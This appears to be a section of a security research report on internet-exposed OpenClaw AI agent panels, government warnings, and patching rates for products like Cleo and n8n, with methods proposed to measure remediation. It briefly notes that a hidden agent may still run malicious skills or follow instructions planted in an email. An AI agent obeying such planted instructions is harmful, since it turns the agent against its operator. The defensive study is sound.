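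Such warnings can reach people who don't follow security news, and an employee can show an official notice to a manager. But neither government knows which residents run OpenClaw, so the warnings can't replace a message to the operator of a particular server.

China went further and, on 11 March 2026, restricted state-run companies and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to a Bloomberg report cited by CyberDesserts. Bank employees had to declare existing copies for a security review, and the restrictions also covered personal phones connected to company networks. Around the same time, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built products on OpenClaw.

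The restrictions could protect government and bank data without much effect on the number of exposed panels, because most of the panels in China were on rented servers rather than office computers. Employees could also move the agent to a private cloud account, where their employer is less likely to find it. A single count can't show a trend, and 20 days may be too short to see one, so the 31 March count doesn't establish CyberDesserts' claim that commercial use in China hadn't slowed.

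Legal duties may work better for organisations that a government can identify. Between 2024 and 2026, Europe's share of exposed industrial equipment fell from 36.5% to 32%. If those percentages apply to Censys's published totals, Europe's count fell from about 47,000 hosts to 43,000 while the worldwide total rose. Censys mentions NIS2, an EU law that sets cybersecurity duties for essential services, as one possible reason, but says the data doesn't establish a cause. Such a law wouldn't cover a hobbyist running an agent on a rented server.

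### How software changes after a flaw becomes public

For its 2026 annual report, Censys studied how quickly the software visible on the internet changes after someone discloses a vulnerability. It tracked four business products from January 2024 to May 2026: Jenkins, which builds and tests software; Cleo MFT, which transfers files; Telerik Report Server, which produces business reports; and Microsoft SharePoint Server, which stores shared documents.

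In *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, Pogorelec (2026) describes results that differed greatly between products. Each month, 5% to 9% of exposed Jenkins servers moved to a newer version, and the rate hardly changed when new vulnerabilities became public. The operators seem to have updated on their own schedule.

Cleo servers normally moved to newer versions much more slowly, at a median of 1.9% a month. In December 2024, two critical flaws in the product became a major concern. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet* explains that the flaws let attackers run commands remotely, and that there were reports of attacks before the public disclosure. CISA added the flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and the Cl0p ransomware gang claimed responsibility for attacks. By January 2025, 63% of returning Cleo servers had moved to a newer version, which would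 have taken nearly three years at the earlier rate.

Active attacks therefore seem to have pushed operators to update much more than disclosure alone did. But the CISA listing, the gang's claims and the news coverage came close together, so the study can't show which of them mattered most. The 63% also covers only servers that Censys saw again, which leaves out any that operators had disconnected. Attackers may have already stolen data in December from servers that operators updated to a safe version in January.

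For all four products, the share of servers on the oldest versions changed by about one percentage point or less over the whole period. Pogorelec suggests these servers are probably abandoned. If so, better advisories won't help much, because nobody will read them, and only the hosting company or network owner can take the servers offline.

The four products aren't AI agents, and companies may maintain them differently from a personal assistant. Still, the Cleo case suggests that operators act quickly when widespread exploitation is confirmed, which apparently hadn't happened with OpenClaw's early flaws. In its notice about the malicious-link flaw, the University of Toronto said there was no confirmed widespread exploitation. That was useful information, but it also gave busy operators a reason to wait.

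Slow patching is also an old problem. SANS Internet Storm Center (2025) used Shodan data to count the systems that still had flaws attackers were known to use. It concluded that organisations were still patching far too slowly, with a few exceptions such as a well-known Citrix flaw from 2019.

The best data on patching among AI products is for the workflow tool n8n. Sabin reports that roughly 77,000 copies run versions with a recent critical flaw, which is about 68% of the nearly 114,000 exposed. Pogorelec's figure is 76.1% because it excludes servers that don't show their version, which implies that about 101,000 do.

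Both percentages describe one moment, so they don't show how quickly operators patch. Even careful operators might not have installed a fix that n8n released the day before the scan, but the same percentage would be much worse if the fix were three months old. A second scan of the same servers a month later would distinguish slow patching from bad timing. The old versions are worrying in either case, because n8n stores the credentials for every service in its workflows.

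### Did disclosure reduce OpenClaw's exposure?

CyberDesserts attributes some of the fall in visible OpenClaw agents after February 2026 to public scrutiny and security warnings. But the fall may only reflect differences between two companies' counting methods, and Censys's own counts don't show the same pattern.

| Date in 2026 | Panels or instances in Censys data |
|---|---|
| 11 January | 2 |
| 31 January | 21,639 |
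| 31 March | 63,070 |
| 7 April | 85,478 |
| October (published) | More than 54,000 |

The first figure dates from six days after OpenClaw released its first version with a control panel, according to Pogorelec. Censys's January search and the March search both missed some panels, so the true growth was probably less regular than the table suggests. A wider search may also explain much of the jump in the first week of April. But none of the figures shows a fall in the two months after SecurityScorecard's announcement in February.

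OpenClaw's count does seem to have fallen after April, by at least a third if Censys counted the same way both times. But the number of exposed AI systems of all kinds grew by 63% between October 2025 and July 2026. The drop was therefore probably due to something specific to OpenClaw, such as safer defaults or fewer users, and not to a general increase in caution about AI software.

There are at least four possible explanations for a fall, and they would leave different evidence.

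| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Operators closed their panels or limited them to a private network | The same machine still answers on other ports, but the panel is no longer reachable |
| Hiding | Operators moved their panels behind public tunnels | OpenClaw pages appear at new tunnel addresses |
| Abandonment | Operators stopped using the agent or deleted the server | The whole machine disappears, and downloads of OpenClaw updates fall |
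| Changed methods | The scanner looked for something different | The old and new searches give different totals on the same day |

CyberDesserts thinks most of the missing agents had just become invisible to scanners, but it didn't track individual machines, so this is a guess. It rightly warns that being hidden doesn't make an agent safe, since the agent may still run malicious skills or follow instructions in an email. The panel may also still be exposed, depending on how the operator hid it. A private network that admits only the owner's devices closes the exposure, but a public tunnel without a login leaves the panel open to anyone who learns its address.

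Researchers could settle much of this by following a random sample of a few hundred panels from an early scan. They would need a way to recognise each machine, because its address may be reassigned to a different one. Most of the machines in the March search also had a remote-login service open to the internet. This service normally shows every visitor an identity key, which usually stays the same until somebody reinstalls the machine. If the key is still there but the panel has gone, the operator probably closed or moved the panel. If both have gone, the operator may have deleted the server or put everything behind a firewall.

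Even a confirmed repair wouldn't show that the warning caused it, because the operator may have installed an update for a new feature and received a safer default with it. Someone with thousands of warnings to send could test their effect by sending them in random order over a week or two and comparing, each day, the operators already warned with those still waiting. The difference in repair rates would show how many operators acted because of the warning. Randomizing the order wouldn't slow down a sender who can't contact everyone on the first day anyway.
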